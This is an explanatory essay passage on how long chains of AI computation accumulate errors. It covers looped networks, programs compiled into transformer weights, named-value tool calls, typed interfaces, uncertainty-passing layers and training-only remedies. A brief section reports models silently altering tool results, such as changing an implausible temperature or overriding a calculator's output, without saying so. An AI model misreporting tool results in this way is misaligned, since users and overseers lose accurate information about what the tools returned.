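The method solved 99.8% of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 84.8% for the best earlier repeating network and 2.6% for an ordinary 64-layer network. On mazes it reached 93.0%, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. Training used at most 16 passes, but accuracy kept improving in tests with up to 1,024 passes, equivalent to more than 40,000 layers. In an analog chain that accumulates noise, extra steps should make the result worse. *Solve the Loop* (2026) warns that a neural network trained for a fixed number of passes may also fail if it runs for longer, whereas training on the settled state favours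 convergence.

The network can settle into a wrong state, which Huang and colleagues call a spurious attractor. If a puzzle has both a correct and a spurious attractor, trying more starting points raises the chance of reaching the correct one, but if it has no correct attractor, neither more starting points nor more passes help. The network restores its state to a stable value, but the stable values are different for every puzzle and nobody can list them in advance. At 99.8% accuracy, a chain that needs 350 correct puzzle solutions in a row has about an even chance of success, and at 93% accuracy, a chain with the same chance can be only about ten puzzles long.

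### Programs that run exactly inside a transformer

People can also calculate a transformer's weights instead of training them. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) showed that a transformer with suitable weights can work as a general computer when it runs in a loop. Its design used ten layers to carry out a single type of instruction. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) fits 22 types into eight layers, and each pass through the layers executes one instruction of a compiled C program.

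Loom stores each bit of memory as −1 or 1. The last layer rounds any value within 0.1 of either number to that number, so it restores the signal with a stated noise margin. Loom also gives very little attention to wrong addresses. To fetch an instruction, attention compares a ten-bit address with the address of every column in memory. The right address scores 10, and an address with one wrong bit scores 8. Loom multiplies the scores by 10 before it applies the exponential function, so an address with one wrong bit gets $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, of the weight of the right one. All the wrong addresses together get about two parts in 100 million, far less than the margin allows.

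Turkcan ran a Sudoku solver and a playable game of Snake this way. The design passed all 111 tests, which took up to 1,000 instructions each, and correctly subtracted all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers.

The guarantee doesn't cover programs that break Loom's rules. For example, one instruction finds the position of a value in memory and requires the value to occur only once. Suppose it occurs at positions 3 and 9, which are 0011 and 1001 in binary. Attention then averages the two addresses. Bits are represented as −1 and 1, so the two bits where the addresses differ average to 0, which isn't a valid bit.

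A design from the AI company Percepta runs much longer programs. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that programmers can translate C into. To add 3 and 5, the model writes instructions that load the two numbers and add them. It then executes these instructions by writing 03, 05 and 08, without calling an outside program.

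The difficult part is finding the right item in a long history. Percepta's model gives the item at memory position $j$ the key $(2j, -j^2)$ and looks up position $i$ with the query $(i, 1)$. Attention then scores each item as

$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2,$$

which is highest when $j = i$. In a search for position 5, for example, positions 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. The model takes only the top item, so the others contribute nothing. Because each key has just two numbers, a geometric shortcut can find the top item without scanning the whole history, and the time per lookup grows only with the logarithm of the length.

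Tzamos reports millions of correct steps at more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, and a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. A blogger at austegard.com rebuilt the idea and found that the output of the compiled weights matched a reference interpreter's token for token on every test program (*Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*).

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that producing one token at a time makes a long chain certain to fail. It works because the weights leave practically no chance of error at each step, so it is weak evidence about models that learn from text. Number formats still limit its exactness. The right position's score always exceeds its neighbours' by exactly 1, but a standard 32-bit format can represent every whole number only up to about 16.8 million. Squares calculated directly in that format are therefore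 exact only up to position 4,096, and a larger memory needs wider numbers or a different method.

Fitting exact calculation into an existing language model takes a lot of memory or computation. In *LM2*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) put a small story generator inside the chat model Qwen3.5-0.8B. The chat model's 16-bit format can't represent every whole number above 256, so they trained the generator to use small integers and neurons that are either on or off. The combined model takes up 18.1 gigabytes, compared with about 1.6 for 0.8 billion parameters at two bytes each. An earlier system, which ran a story generator on a processor simulated inside the chat model, needed about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story. The new one needs one token, but it predicts text less well, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894 (lower is better). In the tested runs, it reproduced its generator's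 output exactly, so the stories are only as good as the generator can write.

These designs come closest to meeting all three requirements, but they cover only the execution of a program. Something still has to choose the right program, and in Chawla and Dhiman's system the ordinary chat model does this by determining whether a user wants a story. An outside interpreter would execute the program just as exactly with far less computation. Tzamos prefers to run programs inside the model partly because every step then appears in its output, which is useful, but an outside interpreter can also log each step.

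### Names in place of values

Other proposals leave the network unchanged and put exact rules around it. Erik Meijer, in *Virtual Machinations* (2024), treats a language model as one part of a "neural computer" whose instruction set is the available tools. The model guesses which instruction comes next, much like a processor's branch predictor, and an ordinary program carries it out.

Meijer is mainly concerned that models alter the results they get from tools. If a weather tool returns 10,000°F for Palo Alto, the model may silently change it to a more plausible 100°F. His remedy is modeled on processor instructions, which usually refer to storage locations called registers. The model requests the weather and names the result, for example @weatherPaloAlto. The program stores the value under that name and shows the value to the user, but the model sees only the name. If the model writes an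 invalid call, the program can go back and request another.

Meijer, in *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility* (2025), applies this to arithmetic. When a calculator wrongly returned 0 for 1 + 2, the model still answered 3. When results have names, the model stores the result as @Sum and then outputs a request for twice @Sum, and the program supplies the numbers.

This protects values well because they never pass through the model. In the hardest version of Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, the most common failure was that the controlling model copied wrong numbers from one call to the next, and this approach would have prevented it. The model could still put the names in the wrong order. And a model that can't see a reading of 10,000°F can't warn anyone that the thermometer is broken. A program could check for impossible temperatures, but only if someone thought to write that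 rule.

### What a typed interface catches

Several programming tools let developers specify what a model call should return. In DSPy, which began at Stanford University, a programmer declares the inputs and outputs of each call, and the software turns that declaration into a prompt. It can also test different instructions and examples and keep those that score best on a measure the programmer supplies. The rest of the program can then use the call like any other function.

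For the online shop, a declaration might look like this:

`last_refund_date(policy: text, ordered: date, delivered: date) -> date`

Suppose a customer orders an item on 1 May 2026 and receives it on 8 May, and the policy allows 30 days from delivery.

| Model's answer | Does it pass the type check? | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| "30 days after it arrives" | No, so the program asks again | It isn't a date |
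| 31 May 2026 | Yes | No, it counts from the order date |
| 7 June 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The type check keeps the malformed answer out of the rest of the program but lets the wrong date through. If 10% of the model's answers are malformed, 5% are wrong dates and 85% are right, about 5.6% of the dates the program receives will be wrong after retries have removed all the malformed answers.

Stricter types catch more errors. Meijer describes a model that sent a calculator the expression "10+9+8+...+1+0". The call passed its type check, which required only text, but the calculator couldn't evaluate the dots. A type that accepts only complete arithmetic expressions would reject this one. It would still accept 10 × (10 − 1) / 2, which gives 45 instead of the correct sum, 55.

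Typed interfaces have fixed valid states, but they restore only the form of an answer. They meet Dijkstra's test for whether an output is a date, but whether it is the right date still depends on the model.

### Layers that keep the uncertainty

Some writers doubt that a layer over AI should hide uncertainty. In an essay for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh of Google DeepMind starts from the same remark by Dijkstra as Seemann does but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that intelligence is generally probabilistic, so new abstractions should embrace uncertainty and adapt to changing conditions. They should specify what kinds of uncertain output each layer produces, how uncertainty passes from one layer to the next, and what guarantees remain. He also wants them to act as "firebreaks" that stop a small error in one part from spreading through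 the system. He admits he has no finished design.

Passing on a model's uncertainty can help contain errors. Suppose a model reads a handwritten invoice and judges that the amount is £1,200 with 70% probability and £7,200 with 30%. If it passes on only the more likely amount, the next program treats £1,200 as certain, even though it has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the model passes on both amounts, a program with access to the original order can choose the right one.

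This can also meet Dijkstra's standard of precision, because "70% likely" is an exact statement, with rules for combining it with other probabilities. But the probabilities have to be accurate. Because they vary continuously, nothing rounds 70% back to 60% when 60% is the right figure, and later programs will calculate with the wrong number. The layer would need regular measurements of how often its 70% judgments are right. Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that models' confidence has come to match their accuracy more closely, but that models have not improved at separating their successes from their failures.

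In *Do not turn AI into software* (2026), the software architect Uwe Friedrichsen objects more broadly to treating AI as if it could become ordinary software. He points out that software runs the same way every time but requires exact instructions and can't handle ambiguity. AI agents can often turn a vague request into something useful, and he considers unpredictable behaviour a drawback that comes with that ability. He thinks people are wrong to expect that AI can become as reliable as software.

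Friedrichsen argued earlier, in the series *Software*, that abstractions make descriptions shorter but remove choices, which explains part of the difficulty. Someone who needs one of those choices back may have to write a description many times longer. "Give customers a fair refund" is short because it leaves almost everything open. A version with a fixed meaning would have to cover late parcels, damaged goods and partial returns, and would be close to a program.

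This is a good argument against forcing every part of an AI system into fixed states, but most systems don't need to use one approach throughout. An agent can interpret a customer's angry email, where ambiguity is unavoidable, and pass the order number to an ordinary program that calculates the refund. The interpretation can still be wrong, so the agent should confirm it with the customer before the refund is issued.

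### Whether better training would be enough

Another reply is that models may become so accurate that nobody needs a new layer. Engineers made hardware noise negligible without the new logic von Neumann wanted, but they used gates that restore every signal, so this history doesn't show that lower noise alone would have been enough.

The best evidence for this reply comes from *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, in which Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters to run programs in MicroPy, a small language they designed. The training programs were random, and none took more than 128 lines to work through. They then tested the transformer on programs that people had written for tasks such as binary multiplication and logic puzzles. It got every token right, even when the working ran to 7,552 lines.

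This result depended on the setup as well as on training. MicroPy has a small set of operations and a fixed vocabulary, and the model writes a discrete token after every calculation. When the model finishes part of a calculation, separate software deletes the intermediate steps and keeps only the result, so the context doesn't fill up. The setup therefore supplied the valid states and the restoration, while training made failures rare. How rare is uncertain, because a model that errs once every 2,500 lines on average would have a 5% chance of completing 7,552 lines without a mistake.

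Very long chains still need much lower error rates. Reducing errors from one in 1,000 steps to one in 100 million takes about 17 halvings. If each halving took seven months, as each doubling of METR's task horizons did, the reduction would take about ten years. Voting can reach such rates much sooner, but only if the steps are small and the errors are independent. Better training may be the only remedy for errors of meaning, which neither voting nor a type check reliably catches.

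The positions make different predictions about long tasks:

| Position | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Long chains need an exact layer | With the same model, systems that restore their state pull further ahead as tasks get longer |
| Layers should keep uncertainty | Systems that pass on accurate probabilities do better than those that pass on one answer, especially with ambiguous inputs |
| AI can't become like software | Systems that handle open-ended requests keep failing at a noticeable rate, and making them exact costs them flexibility |
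| Better training is enough | The advantage of adding a layer shrinks towards zero with each generation of models |

Researchers could test the first and last of these predictions by giving several generations of models the same long tasks, with and without a restoring layer. Some of the tasks would have to lack an exact checker, because ordinary programs can already keep many errors from building up in tasks that have one.
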